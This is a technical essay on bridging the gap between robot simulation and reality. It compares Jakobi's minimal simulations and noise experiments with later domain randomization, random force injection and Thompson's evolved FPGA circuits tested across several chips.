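Steps 6 and 7 both use randomness, but in different amounts. The implementation aspects can vary wildly because the designer wants the controller not to rely on them at all, while the base set can vary only moderately because the controller still needs it. Too much noise can also make the controller depend on the added noise, which Jakobi and colleagues had already observed, according to the 2007 review *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics*.

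Step 3 is a separate claim and doesn't involve randomness. A controller that tangles the robot's legs will never run on the real robot, so the simulation of the tangle can be completely wrong, as long as the error doesn't give that controller a higher score than a good one.

### An eight-legged robot

Jakobi tested the method on an octopod, an eight-legged robot about 30 cm long. Two motors drive each leg, one horizontally and one vertically, so the controller has to coordinate sixteen motors. The robot was supposed to wander around, turn away from objects that its infrared sensors detected, and back away from anything that touched its bumpers or whiskers.

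A conventional simulator would need to compute what happens when two legs collide, when the belly drags on the floor, or when four legs push forward and four push backward. These cases are hard to model, but none of them happens when the robot walks properly, so Jakobi modeled only proper walking.

The simulation has no forces and no friction. It describes the robot's movement by two numbers, the speeds of its left and right sides:

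speed of a side = sum over its four legs of (distance the leg moves × weight)

The weight is between 0 and 1 and increases as the leg is lowered. In Jakobi's example, all four legs on one side move 0.1 units. Two push the body forward with a weight of 0.8, and the other two swing the opposite way with a weight of 0.2. The side's speed is 0.08 + 0.08 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.12.

This is physically wrong, since a leg in the air can't move the robot. But a walking leg returns to where it started, so at a constant height its two strokes cancel out. The leg helps only if it is lower while pushing than while swinging back, and it helps most if it pushes from the floor and swings back as high as possible. The false contribution from the raised leg is then close to zero, so the model becomes more accurate as the controller gets better at exploiting it.

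The simulation also assumes that the four lowest legs support the robot. It subtracts a small penalty from the fitness if the robot's center of gravity lies outside the polygon formed by their feet, and another if those legs are too high to keep the belly off the ground.

The sensor model is even simpler. Jakobi did not simulate a room with obstacles. Each fitness test had four phases of five simulated seconds, in random order, and in each phase the program set the sensors to fixed values for one situation. With L and R as the speeds of the left and right sides, the fitness increased at each step as follows:

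| Situation | Fitness gained, before penalties | Behavior rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| No object | L + R | Walk forward |
| Object on the left | L − R | Turn right on the spot |
| Object on the right | R − L | Turn left on the spot |
| Object touches the front | −L − R | Walk backward |

Jakobi fixed part of the network's structure in advance. He gave each leg an identical copy of a six-neuron circuit, linked the copies symmetrically, and let the sensors switch connections on and off. This left 177 numbers for evolution to set.

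Reliably fit controllers evolved in practically every run within about 3,500 generations. This took around 14 hours on a workstation and simulated more than 11 weeks of robot time, so it was over 130 times as fast as testing on the robot. Jakobi then loaded evolved controllers into the real octopod, which walked, turned away from objects on either side, and backed away from anything it hit.

### What the octopod result supports

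Jakobi added no random variation to this simulation, so the experiment provides no evidence that steps 6 and 7 work. Jakobi argues that the variation in step 7 could be left out because the definition of satisfactory walking was loose enough to absorb the modeling errors. The real robot might walk a little more jerkily or quickly than the simulated one, but it still walked. Step 6 seemed unnecessary because the sensor model was so simple that it contained nothing else for a controller to rely on.

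The simulation did keep some details fixed. An infrared sensor that detected an object always read exactly 200. The bumper signal lasted one second, but the controller earned fitness for reversing throughout the five-second phase. If the next phase had no object in it, the sensors did not change when it began, so the network had only elapsed time as a cue to stop reversing. These fixed details were probably harmless, since it hardly matters how long a robot backs up after a bump.

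The experiment supports step 3, because a model that was badly wrong about most possible movements produced controllers that walked on a real robot. How well they walked is harder to say. Jakobi claims "perfect transference to reality" in the abstract but describes the walking as satisfactory in the results. The report gives no count of trials or falls and no measured speed. Jakobi acknowledges that readers have to accept a "bald statement of fact", because the robot had no leg position sensors to record and the printed page couldn't show a video. The report does include a trace of one controller's motor signals during a simulated fitness test. The signals form a tripod gait, which reverses on one side for turning and on both sides for backing up.

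There was also no comparison with a more detailed simulator or a different network, which means much of the success could have come from the network's built-in symmetry or from an easy task.

A footnote makes this more plausible. A bug in one early version of the program effectively applied the penalty for instability at random, yet controllers evolved with it still did the task satisfactorily on the real robot. Jakobi found this surprising and doesn't explain it, but the formula for speed may help explain why. It adds up the legs' contributions, so the total is the same whether the legs push together or take turns, and only the two penalties favor coordination between legs. With the stability penalty reduced to noise, controllers still lost points under the belly penalty if they didn't keep the four lowest legs low. Combined with the symmetrical network, that may have been enough to produce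 a stable gait.

### Where the argument can fail

The designer has to know the base set in advance. Jakobi concedes that for many robots and behaviors, the dynamics needed for success may not be obvious ahead of time or different in kind from other dynamics. The octopod was a favorable case because good walking is easy to recognize and much simpler to model than bad walking. Thompson's tone discriminator is close to the worst case, since nobody could have listed beforehand the physics it came to use.

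The base set can be wrong in two ways. If the simulation contains something that reality lacks, step 6 can stop the controller from relying on it. But if reality contains something relevant that the simulation lacks, there is nothing in the program to vary. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports an example of the second problem. A robot hand at OpenAI was trained to turn a block, and the block's edge sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand didn't have, so the policy had never been trained with the hole. Small random forces had been applied to the simulated block to cover unmodeled effects, but they don't closely reproduce the effect of a hole catching and holding an edge.

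Step 6 also requires the designer to notice every implementation aspect. This is easier in a minimal simulation, a short program the designer wrote, than in a general-purpose physics engine. The designer can still miss something even when the variation is very wide. In *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping*, Tobin, Biewald and colleagues (2017) trained a gripper on millions of random objects, each made of up to 15 parts stuck together. The shapes varied widely, but no object combined parts of different densities. Tobin and colleagues think this omission was a likely reason the real robot had trouble with a hammer.

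Even a detail that does vary may vary too rarely to expose a dependence on it, as the calculation for chips showed. Step 5 requires "a sufficient number of trials" without giving a number. It also requires a fitness test that only the intended behavior can satisfy, which assumes the scoring has no flaws and provides no way to find them.

In *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, Stanton objects to the amount of problem-specific work that minimal simulations require. He proposes instead adding random noise to the weights of the controller's neural network each time the program builds it, whatever the task, so the designer doesn't have to name a base set. But a controller that tolerates small changes to its own weights may still rely on a false feature of the simulator, particularly one that gives the same large advantage every time. Stanton's preliminary test, which varied the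 friction in a simulator, concerns robustness and not exclusivity.

Specifying a base set has a drawback even when the designer gets it right, because evolution can't discover a strategy that uses anything outside it. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target. One strategy it learned was to press on one side of the puck, tip it up slightly and then slide it. A minimal simulation might well have modeled the puck as only sliding flat along the table, which would have ruled this strategy out. The general-purpose physics engine that Peng and colleagues used allowed it, but the same freedom also lets a policy discover the engine's errors.

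### How domain randomization differs

Domain randomization generally starts with an existing simulator, as *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) notes, and varies its parameters. Muratore and colleagues see this direct manipulation as the main difference from the early methods. In Jakobi's method, the designer decides what the controller may rely on and builds a simulator around that decision, whereas in domain randomization the designer mostly decides how uncertain each known parameter is.

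Peng and colleagues randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of every link in the arm, and did little to match the simulator to the real robot. Andrychowicz and colleagues calibrated their simulated hand first and centered many of the ranges on the results. Their ranges are narrower, as one would expect:

| Parameter | Peng and colleagues | Andrychowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the robot's links | 0.25 to 4 times the default | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
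| Joint damping | 0.2 to 20 times | 0.3 to 3 times |
| Controller or actuator gains | 0.5 to 2 times | 0.75 to 1.5 times |

Recent work follows the same pattern. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) multiplies joint stiffness and damping by a factor between 0.3 and 3, though it draws the factor once per parallel simulator instead of once per episode. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) redraws the properties of the robot and its surroundings at every reset and gives the robot a random shove every five seconds.

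Some ranges are wider than the real uncertainty about the parameter. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) ended up varying gravity between 6 and 14 meters per second squared, although the real value is known to be about 9.8. OpenAI's researchers thought they could not model the cube accurately and did not try to calibrate its dynamics, relying on an automated procedure to randomize the simulator. The wide range for gravity presumably compensates for errors elsewhere in the simulator. This is close to Jakobi's idea of using an envelope of noise to mask inaccurate modeling.

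In *Body Randomization Reduces the Sim-to-Real Gap for Compliant Quadruped Locomotion* (2019), Vandesompele, Urbain and colleagues also evolved gaits, for a four-legged robot with springs in its knees. They adjusted ten parameters of a physics simulation until its sensor readings were similar to the real robot's. Then they varied the mass distribution, the stiffness of each spring and the friction of each foot around the calibrated values, and averaged each gait's score over five trials. A simulated foot could therefore slip in many different ways, whereas Jakobi's octopod couldn't slip at all in simulation. Jakobi's method relied on good walkers not slipping much in reality.

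The two approaches also combine trials differently. Step 5 requires high fitness in every trial, which is closer to maximizing the minimum fitness than the average. Domain randomization usually maximizes the average.

### Where the two methods coincide

Domain randomization sometimes follows step 6 exactly. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to locate objects on a table from a single camera image, using only simulated images. The program gave every surface, including the target object's, a random color, gradient or checker pattern. The network therefore could not use color or texture to locate the object and could rely only on its size and shape. In Jakobi's terms, appearance was an implementation aspect and geometry belonged to the base set.

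The same experiment contains a counterpart to step 7. The program moved the camera at random within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box, since the network needed only a roughly known viewpoint. The table height stayed fixed because Tobin and colleagues, working with one uncalibrated camera, needed a known height to reduce the problem to two dimensions. This let the network rely on that height, so its estimates would probably be off on a taller table.

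*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) writes this division as a formula. An image o(x, e) depends on relevant properties x, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones e, such as its texture. Training minimizes the average error over random values of both. If the correct answer doesn't depend on e, this encourages the network to ignore e. Jakobi's term "base set exclusive" describes a network that has fully learned to ignore e. As in step 2, a person still has to decide which properties are relevant.

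A designer can also enforce exclusivity without randomness, by withholding an input. The robot hand at OpenAI has touch sensors in its fingertips, which measure the pressure of a fluid in a small balloon. The reading depends on the force of contact, but also on air pressure, temperature and the shape of the contact. Andrychowicz and colleagues judged this too hard to simulate, so they did not give the policy the readings. The policy therefore can't use touch even where touch would help.

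### How far robot learning credits the earlier work

Tobin and colleagues' March 2017 paper on locating objects mentions several earlier uses of randomized simulators, the oldest from 2015, but does not cite Jakobi. Their October 2017 paper on grasping does cite Jakobi, dates the idea to 1997 at the latest, and summarizes it as completely randomizing whatever has no basis in reality and slightly randomizing whatever does. Peng and colleagues' paper appeared the same month and shares three authors with the grasping paper, but does not cite Jakobi. Andrychowicz and colleagues, who included Tobin, did not cite Jakobi a year later either.

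This pattern suggests that OpenAI's researchers developed domain randomization independently of Jakobi and found his work afterward, but reference lists can't prove what anyone had read. Later authors have given Jakobi more credit. Vandesompele and colleagues cite both Jakobi and Tobin as sources for domain randomization. Muratore and colleagues call the 1995 work by Jakobi's group arguably the first transfer from simulation to reality in robotics, and say that such early work disproves the common belief that domain randomization began with deep learning.

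Researchers in evolutionary robotics kept using the idea in the meantime. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) describes a simulation of floating robots based on measurements of how they moved in the water. The simulation left out fluid dynamics and added random currents, sensor errors and differences between robots. Researchers in the field still cite Jakobi's group, sometimes for a more conventional purpose. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), for example, cites the 1995 work in support of carefully validated simulations with adequate noise.

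The second step, in which the designer writes down what the controller may rely on, has carried over least. Peng and colleagues list the ranges of the physical parameters they randomized, but do not list the details they kept fixed.

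## Experiments that vary the amount and kind of noise

Three years before the octopod experiment, Jakobi's group had directly tested what randomness contributes, which the octopod experiment couldn't show. They repeated the same evolutionary runs with no simulated noise, with noise at the level measured on the robot, and with noise at twice that level.

### Three noise levels on a small robot

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey used a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. Its eight infrared sensors detect nearby objects and can also measure ambient light. Their simulator, which was not a minimal one, used equations for the wheels, the infrared reflections and the light of a lamp, with constants fitted to readings from the real robot.

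The experiments evolved neural networks for two tasks. In the first, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a 50 cm square arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. In the second, it had to approach a 60-watt desk lamp from the far end of a larger arena. Each task had five runs at each noise level, thirty in all, and each run tested 1,000 candidates. The noise followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and the double setting doubled its standard deviation.

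Jakobi and colleagues then loaded the evolved networks into the robot. They gave each network one mark out of 10 for its behavior in simulation and another for how closely its behavior on the robot matched the simulation.

| Task | Simulated noise | Quality in simulation (average) | Match with reality (average) | Match (range over five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 4–8 |
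| Obstacle avoidance | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7–9 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5–8 |
| Light seeking | None | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4–8 |
| Light seeking | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 | 6–10 |
| Light seeking | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 | 2–7 |

The measured noise level gave the best quality and the best match in both tasks. Jakobi and colleagues think it is probably a coincidence that the same level was best for both measures.

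The marks are subjective, and nothing in the paper suggests that the judges were blind to the noise level. Each setting also had only five runs. Randomly shuffling the ten marks between no noise and measured noise would produce a gap as large as the observed one about one time in eight for obstacle avoidance, one in seven for light seeking, and one in 65 for the two tasks combined. So the effect is probably real, if the marks are fair. But with only three noise levels tested, the best level could be anywhere between none and double the measured amount.

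One of the obstacle avoiders evolved without noise always turned through exactly ninety degrees. In a noiseless simulator, the robot reacts identically every time it meets the same situation, so four such turns brought it back to its original heading and it could go around the room forever, scoring well. The real Khepera never responds in exactly the same way twice, so its turns were always slightly off and it never settled into the loop. The network was also blind on one side. This had presumably not mattered in simulation, where the loop kept obstacles away from that side, but the real robot hit things. The strategy depended on the simulator's perfect repeatability, and even a little noise would have lowered its score.

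The other failure came from too much noise. One light seeker had a sensor on each side, and each sensor drove the opposite wheel, so light on the left sped up the right wheel and turned the robot toward the lamp. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors received only a little light. The network's inputs divide the readings into bands, and at that angle the two readings could not both rise out of the lowest band at once, so the two wheels never received a forward signal at the same time. Doubled noise occasionally pushed the readings out of that band, and when this happened on both sides at once, the simulated robot drove forward.

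On the real robot, which had less noise, the same network jittered from side to side, crept toward the lamp, and occasionally backed into the rear wall. It scored 7 for its behavior in simulation but only 2 for its match with reality, the lowest match score of the thirty. Jakobi and colleagues don't report running it in the simulator at a lower noise level, which would have tested their explanation.

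This is dependence on added noise, and adding more would not have cured it. A better remedy might be to draw the noise level at random for each trial, sometimes close to zero. A controller that needed a lot of noise would then score lower in the quiet trials.

### Noise that several sensors share

In the 1990s, researchers usually gave each simulated sensor its own independent noise. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, tested whether the noise in real sensors is independent. She placed two light sensors an inch apart, ran them from separate circuit boards and batteries so that the power supply couldn't link them, and read both once a second for a minute. Their readings had a correlation of 5% with a 75-watt bulb one foot away, 85% with the bulb two feet away, and 98% in a room with the shades drawn and the lights off. Neighboring pixels of a video camera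 had correlations of 14% to 37%.

A little algebra shows why this matters. If two sensors each have noise of variance σ², and their noise has correlation ρ, then

- the variance of the difference between their readings is 2σ²(1 − ρ)
- the variance of the average of their readings is σ²(1 + ρ)/2

With independent noise (ρ = 0), the difference between two sensor readings has a noise variance of 2σ², and their average has a noise variance of 0.5σ². With ρ = 0.98, these variances are 0.04σ² and 0.99σ². A simulator with independent noise can therefore have the right amount of noise on every sensor and still exaggerate the noise variance in a left-right comparison by a factor of fifty. Averaging two sensors also improves a controller's performance in the simulator, but would hardly help on the real robot. Raising or lowering the noise level corrects neither error, because the independence is a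 fixed detail of the simulator.

In Meeden's experiment, a Khepera robot stayed in one place and had to keep turning to center itself on a light, while a random disturbance changed its heading every fifth step. Meeden compared independent noise with noise split about evenly between a shared part and an independent part, at totals of 5% and 10%, and did ten runs with each kind of noise at each total. In each run, the population evolved for 50 generations in simulation. Meeden then tested the best network on the real robot, let its descendants evolve there for five more generations, and tested again.

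At 5% noise, final fitness on the robot averaged 0.795 with the shared component and 0.763 without it, a statistically significant difference. At 10%, the averages were 0.770 and 0.757, a small difference. Immediately after the transfer, fitness fell sharply for both noise models. It fell further with independent noise, but not significantly further.

Meeden's data support the claim that controllers from the simulator with the better noise model were a better starting point for more evolution on the robot. This is narrower than Meeden's conclusion that the better noise model significantly improved transfer. Only one of the four comparisons (two noise levels, each tested before and after the extra evolution) showed a significant gain, and it was small. Meeden also measured the correlations on light sensors that differed from the Khepera's, and chose the even split as a compromise between bright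 and dark conditions.

### The same noise, redrawn or frozen

Evolved circuits supply a sharper contrast. In 2001, Miller and Hartmann, in *Untidy Evolution*, evolved a circuit that multiplies two 2-bit numbers, entirely in simulation, from what they called messy gates. Each gate is a multiplexer, which passes on input *a* or input *b* depending on a control input *c*, with a random error on top:

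y = a(1 − c) + bc + mr

Here *r* is a random number between −1 and 1, different for each gate, and *m* sets the size of the error for the whole circuit. When *m* is 0, every gate is an ordinary digital gate. Fitness was the number of output bits, out of 64, that were correct after rounding.

In the first set of runs, each candidate faced 15 different sets of random errors, and evolution stopped only when a circuit got all 64 bits right in all 15. Evolution took about 2,000 generations on average without noise and more than 30,000 with *m* = 0.25. Miller and Hartmann then tested the finished circuits on 50 new sets of errors. Average fitness fell slightly below 64, and the drop was larger at higher noise. This is the selection effect from the earlier formulas, in which a circuit chosen for passing 15 particular sets of errors can fail on a new one.

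Circuits evolved with more noise took more generations, but they did somewhat better when the noise rose above the level they had evolved with. They also tended to be smaller, probably because every additional gate adds another error.

Large noisy circuits even tolerated a gate output stuck at 1, a fault that had never occurred during evolution. This result is less clear-cut, because small circuits showed no clear trend. To get large ones, Miller and Hartmann had to reward size and accept circuits that were not fully correct. Circuits evolved to tolerate such faults tolerated them better, but took more computation to evolve.

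In another set of runs, Miller and Hartmann drew each gate's random error once and kept it for the whole run. They also gave extra fitness to circuits with fewer gates. Seven of these gates seems to be the minimum for a digital multiplier, but some runs produced working multipliers with six. One six-gate circuit, evolved with *m* = 0.4, had gates with constant offsets such as +0.398 and −0.391, which it used in place of another gate. According to a companion paper, Miller and Hartmann's *Evolving messy gates for fault tolerance*, six-gate circuits appeared only when *m* was above 0.2, and then in only a few percent of runs.

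Miller and Hartmann tested these circuits only with the offsets present during evolution. But if seven gates is the digital minimum, a six-gate circuit must get at least one bit wrong when its offsets are set to zero.

Both sets of runs use the same gate formula and the same distribution of *r*. The evolved circuits tolerated the errors when they were redrawn, but relied on them when they were frozen. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the frozen runs also rewarded small circuits and went up to much higher noise. But unlike Thompson's chip, the simulated circuit has no hidden physics, so researchers can inspect every offset that the multiplier relies on.

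### Random forces instead of random parameters

Domain randomization of a robot's dynamics usually requires choosing ranges for dozens of parameters. A much simpler option is to leave the parameters fixed and apply disturbing forces to the simulated robot. *Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) compared the two methods on a Sawyer, an industrial arm with seven joints. The arm had to reach a point above a table, push a block to a target, or tilt a cardboard plate so that an object slid to a marked spot without falling off.

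All the methods began from the same simulator, with the arm's dynamics fitted to the real one. Domain randomization then redrew its parameters for each episode, 56 of them for reaching and 67 for pushing. Random force injection kept the parameters fixed and applied a fresh random force to each joint, and to any object, at every time step. It had only 7 to 13 ranges to set. A third version added noise and delays to the robot's observations. Each task had seven real trials per target position, with three positions for reaching and pushing and one for sliding. These are the results for policies without memory:

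| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding | Object fell off the plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 4 of 21 | 4 of 21 | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Domain randomization | 13 of 21 | 7 of 21 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Random forces | 18 of 21 | 17 of 21 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Random forces and observation noise | 15 of 21 | 8 of 21 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Training with random forces gave the highest success rate on every task and took a few hours to tune, compared with several days for domain randomization. On the sliding task, however, it produced an aggressive policy that got the object to the target once and dropped it four times. The domain-randomized policy never dropped the object but also never got it to the target.

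Part of the gap in pushing arose in simulation. The domain-randomized policy succeeded in only 55% of trials in its own simulator, against 100% for random forces, so it had not learned the task properly before it was tested on the robot. Valassakis and colleagues deliberately limited the tuning for each task to two rounds of adjustment after training, and more might have helped. They see no strong overall winner and conclude only that random forces did no worse and took much less work.

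Policies with memory mostly did worse than those without. The episodes in this experiment lasted six to eight seconds at ten decisions a second, which may be too short for a policy to identify anything useful about its simulator. Chen and colleagues' theorem, in which a policy needs memory to work out which simulator it is in, is about long episodes, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict it.

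For legged robots, by contrast, Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization* that policies trained with random forces alone were less robust than policies trained with randomized dynamics. To fix this, they also applied a random torque to each joint that stayed constant for a whole episode.

The two disturbances build up differently. Over 100 time steps, a constant push of size 1 adds up to 100, while independent pushes of typical size 1 mostly cancel and typically add up to about √100 = 10. Noise redrawn at every step therefore resembles a series of small knocks, while a constant offset resembles a heavier body or a misaligned joint. The errors in Meeden's experiment were correlated between sensors, and here they are correlated over time. In both cases, adding the right amount of noise isn't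 enough if the noise lacks those correlations.

Campanaro and colleagues trained with constant offsets in half of the parallel simulators and forces that changed at each step in the other half. When they changed the robot's mass in a second simulator, policies trained with this combination performed 53% better on average than policies trained with the changing forces alone. Two real four-legged robots, the ANYmal C and the Unitree A1, also walked using policies trained this way.

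When the researchers also pushed on the robot's body during training, forces above 5 newtons (roughly the weight of half a kilogram) led to a gait in which the robot jumped with all four feet at once. This gait resisted shoves well but wasted energy and was unsuitable for the real robot, so they restricted the noise to the joints.

For a humanoid robot, *HiLo* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) added a random delay in the motor commands to both kinds of random torque, since motors that carry a heavy upper body respond late. In simulated tests with altered mass, altered motor settings and outside forces, controllers trained this way handled moderate changes, while those trained with full domain randomization handled every level tested. Zhang and colleagues still preferred the simpler method. Random torques of up to 10% of each motor's maximum were enough for their GR1 robot to walk in reality,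 and larger ones made its motions less smooth, which could have hurt the transfer.

Sometimes neither method is needed. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, a 2020 study of the four-legged Laikago robot, reports that several gaits transferred to the real robot without randomized dynamics, although the same model of robot had failed such a direct transfer in another group's work. Randomizing a parameter mostly didn't improve robustness even to changes in that parameter, except for delays.

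These results don't support a general ranking of the methods. An arm bolted to a table may need less protection against changes in body weight than a walking robot does. And most of the evidence that full randomization is more robust comes from simulated tests that change the same kind of parameter it varies in training.

Nor have others repeated the comparisons, as far as anyone has been able to find. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, graded the main claim of 185 papers on transfer of all kinds. In 145 of them, the comparison isolated the thing whose benefit the paper claimed, but only 15 of those also reported how much results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication that met their definition. (They chose the papers by hand, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.)

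### Errors that no noise setting can imitate

When an experiment changes only the noise and repeats the training, any reliable difference in the result is due to the noise. This kind of experiment can't detect a loophole that raises the score equally at every noise level. Jakobi and colleagues wrote their fitness rule for obstacle avoidance partly to make the robot turn both left and right. Of the fifteen networks they evolved, only two did. Eight turned or looped one way, and five followed walls. Some networks at every noise level did not turn both ways, and fixing that probably requires changing the score or searching longer.

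Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, make the limit precise for domain randomization. In the simplest case, a motor with torque τ accelerates a mass M by *a*, so that Ma = τ. If the simulator raises the mass by ΔM, the equation becomes

Ma = τ − ΔM × a

which describes the original mass with an extra torque of −ΔM × a. Cha and colleagues rewrite changes in gravity, contact and motor parameters in the same way. Randomizing parameters therefore amounts to adding torques from a particular family, and the simulator's equations determine what is in it. If the real discrepancy is a torque outside that family, no choice of ranges will reproduce it.

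The proposed alternative is to generate the extra torque with a small neural network that takes the robot's current state as input. The network is never trained. The program draws new random weights for it at the start of each episode, so the policy has to cope with a different, arbitrary relationship between state and extra torque each time.

Cha and colleagues used TOCABI, a 180 cm, 100 kg humanoid robot, to compare this with domain randomization and with Campanaro and colleagues' random torques.

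| Test | Domain randomization | Random torques | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success within the training range of parameters (simulation) | 94.1% | 82.3% | 99.7% |
| Success over a wider range (simulation) | 89.5% | 77.9% | 98.4% |
| Walking speed with unmodeled joint stiffness (simulation) | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Real robot on a soft mat | All failed | Some succeeded | Succeeded |

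On the hard laboratory floor, the three methods did about equally well on the real robot, so a trial there would not have revealed that the domain-randomized policies depended on a firm surface. The comparison comes from the inventors of the winning method, but the failure on the mat is what their argument predicts for a simulator that can't vary the softness of the ground.

Random networks cover a broader family of errors, but the designers still chose that family. The torques they produce have a maximum size and depend only on the robot's present state and last action, so they can't fully imitate an effect that depends on earlier history, such as a motor that weakens as it heats up. They also don't model a steady gyroscope error, which changes a sensor reading rather than applying a torque.

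## Tests of evolved and trained circuits on many chips

Thompson planned to score every candidate circuit on about ten FPGAs at different temperatures and supply voltages. The plan is appealing because physical chips already differ from each other, so nobody has to choose a family of errors. Thompson expected no loss of speed, because all the chips could test the same candidate at once.

The plan is limited by how much the ten chips happen to differ. An experimenter can heat the FPGAs or change their supply voltage, but can't increase the manufacturing differences between their transistors. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, could widen the range of simulated gravity until it covered other errors in their simulator.

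### Five chips at the limits of the envelope

A smaller version of the plan followed in Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*. According to Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, a review of the field, Thompson began with the tone discriminator and specified an operational envelope from seven factors that affected its performance:

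- temperature
- power supply
- variations in fabrication
- the chip's packaging
- the electronic surroundings
- the load on the output
- the circuit's position on the chip

Thompson then evolved the final population of the original experiment further on five FPGAs held at the limits of this envelope. According to Whitley and colleagues, he called the apparatus the Evolvatron.

Varying the output load could expose a circuit that needs the oscilloscope on its output pin, which testing on more chips would miss.

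Five chips can't cover the envelope, however, because seven factors have 128 combinations even if each factor has only a low and a high setting. And if each chip stays at one temperature throughout, the search never tests a circuit on the hot chip when it is cold or on the cold chip when it is hot. If heat slows the gates and the hottest chip happens to be naturally fast, the two effects partly cancel, and the five chips differ less in speed than they would from temperature alone. Swapping the temperatures during the run would fix this, but Gordon and Bentley don't say whether Thompson did so.

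They report that "a level of robustness evolved in four out of five cases", which is hard to interpret because they don't explain what a case is. If the cases are separate runs, four successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. If they are the five chips, the circuit failed on one of the chips it had evolved on. Under either reading, we can't tell how it would do on a sixth chip. Gordon and Bentley conclude that the genetic algorithm and the architecture of this FPGA promoted good generalization across operating conditions, which seems too strong for a result of this size.

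Their review also describes a case where varied tests did not help. Miller and Thomson (not Thompson) tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two 3-bit numbers, scoring candidates on only some of the 64 possible inputs. When they used the same inputs for the whole run, the evolved circuits did not work on the others. Drawing a new random set of inputs every generation didn't produce a general multiplier either.

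Generalizing across chips may be easier than generalizing across a multiplier's inputs. Imamura, Foster and Krings pointed out that generalizing is especially hard when every test input carries an equal share of the information about the problem. This is true of the multiplier, where getting 3 × 5 right is little evidence that a circuit will get 6 × 7 right. But two FPGAs of the same model have the same layout and nearly the same components, so a circuit that works on one for ordinary reasons will probably work on the other. It seems that testing on several conditions can steer a search toward a general solution only if doing well on some conditions is evidence of doing well on the rest.

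### Four chips scored by the worst one

In the next experiment, reported by Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, the task was again to tell 1 kHz from 10 kHz within a 10 × 10 block of cells. This time the circuit also received a 6 MHz clock signal, which it was free to use or ignore. A student presentation at the University of São Paulo, Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, gives the scoring rule. Every candidate ran on four FPGAs at once, and each chip *c* got a score

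E(c) = (1/2T) × | sum of *i* over the 1 kHz tones − sum of *i* over the 10 kHz tones | − P(c)

where *i* is again the integrator's reading and T is the number of tones. P is a penalty for unsteady output:

P(c) = w × (1/2T) × sum over all tones of max(R(c) − 1, 0)

The candidate's fitness was the lowest of the four scores. Silva and Floriano don't define R, but they explain that the penalty applies to outputs that oscillate a lot while the input stays the same, so R presumably counts the changes in the output during a tone. The first change isn't penalized, probably because the output has to switch when the tone does.

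Taking the minimum stops a candidate from making up for a bad chip with three good ones. The penalty corrects the score itself, because brief spikes barely change an average voltage. A thousand 10-nanosecond spikes take up 0.002% of a half-second tone. The penalty may also have made Thompson's two correction constants unnecessary. Those constants kept a plain wire from earning fitness, and the new formula omits them. A wire copies every cycle of the input to the output, so in half a second of the slow tone it would change the output hundreds of times and be penalized for nearly all of those changes.

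The search was simpler than before because it kept one circuit instead of a population and used no crossover. A program made three changes at a time, each to the setting of one of the ten multiplexers in a randomly chosen cell (the switches that route signals in and out of the cell). If the circuit then scored worse, the program undid all three changes. A person decided when to stop. When the score is the minimum across the chips, this procedure rejects a change that makes the worst chip slightly worse, even if it helps three others a great deal.

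Silva and Floriano say the resulting circuit works almost perfectly, even when the temperature varies, though nobody can explain exactly why. Gordon and Bentley add that the circuit used the clock, and that a digital simulation of it in PSpice behaved exactly like the real one. Such a simulation can be correct even if nobody understands the circuit. The simulated waveforms contained many transient signals, which led Thompson to hypothesize that evolution can find circuits that have the robustness of digital designs but lie outside the range of digital designs that people consider.

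The match with PSpice is perhaps the best evidence in the experiment. A digital simulation contains none of the stray physics of any particular chip, so it was a new test condition for the circuit. The original tone discriminator failed this kind of test, because Thompson and Layzell never got their simulation of it to behave like the chip.

It is less clear that the improvement came from using four chips, because the clock was also new. The original circuit's only time reference was the physical behavior of its components, including their resistance and capacitance, which changes with temperature and from chip to chip. A 6 MHz clock ticks 3,000 times during the high half of a slow cycle and 300 times during the high half of a fast one, regardless of those properties. Separating the two effects would require evolving one circuit with a clock on a single chip and another without a clock on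 four chips.

Neither account of the experiment mentions a test on a fifth chip or at a temperature outside the range used during evolution. Four chips are also too few to reliably reveal that a circuit depends on a quirk most chips share. If 90% of all chips have the quirk, all four will have it about two times in three.

### A real transistor array in a simulated world

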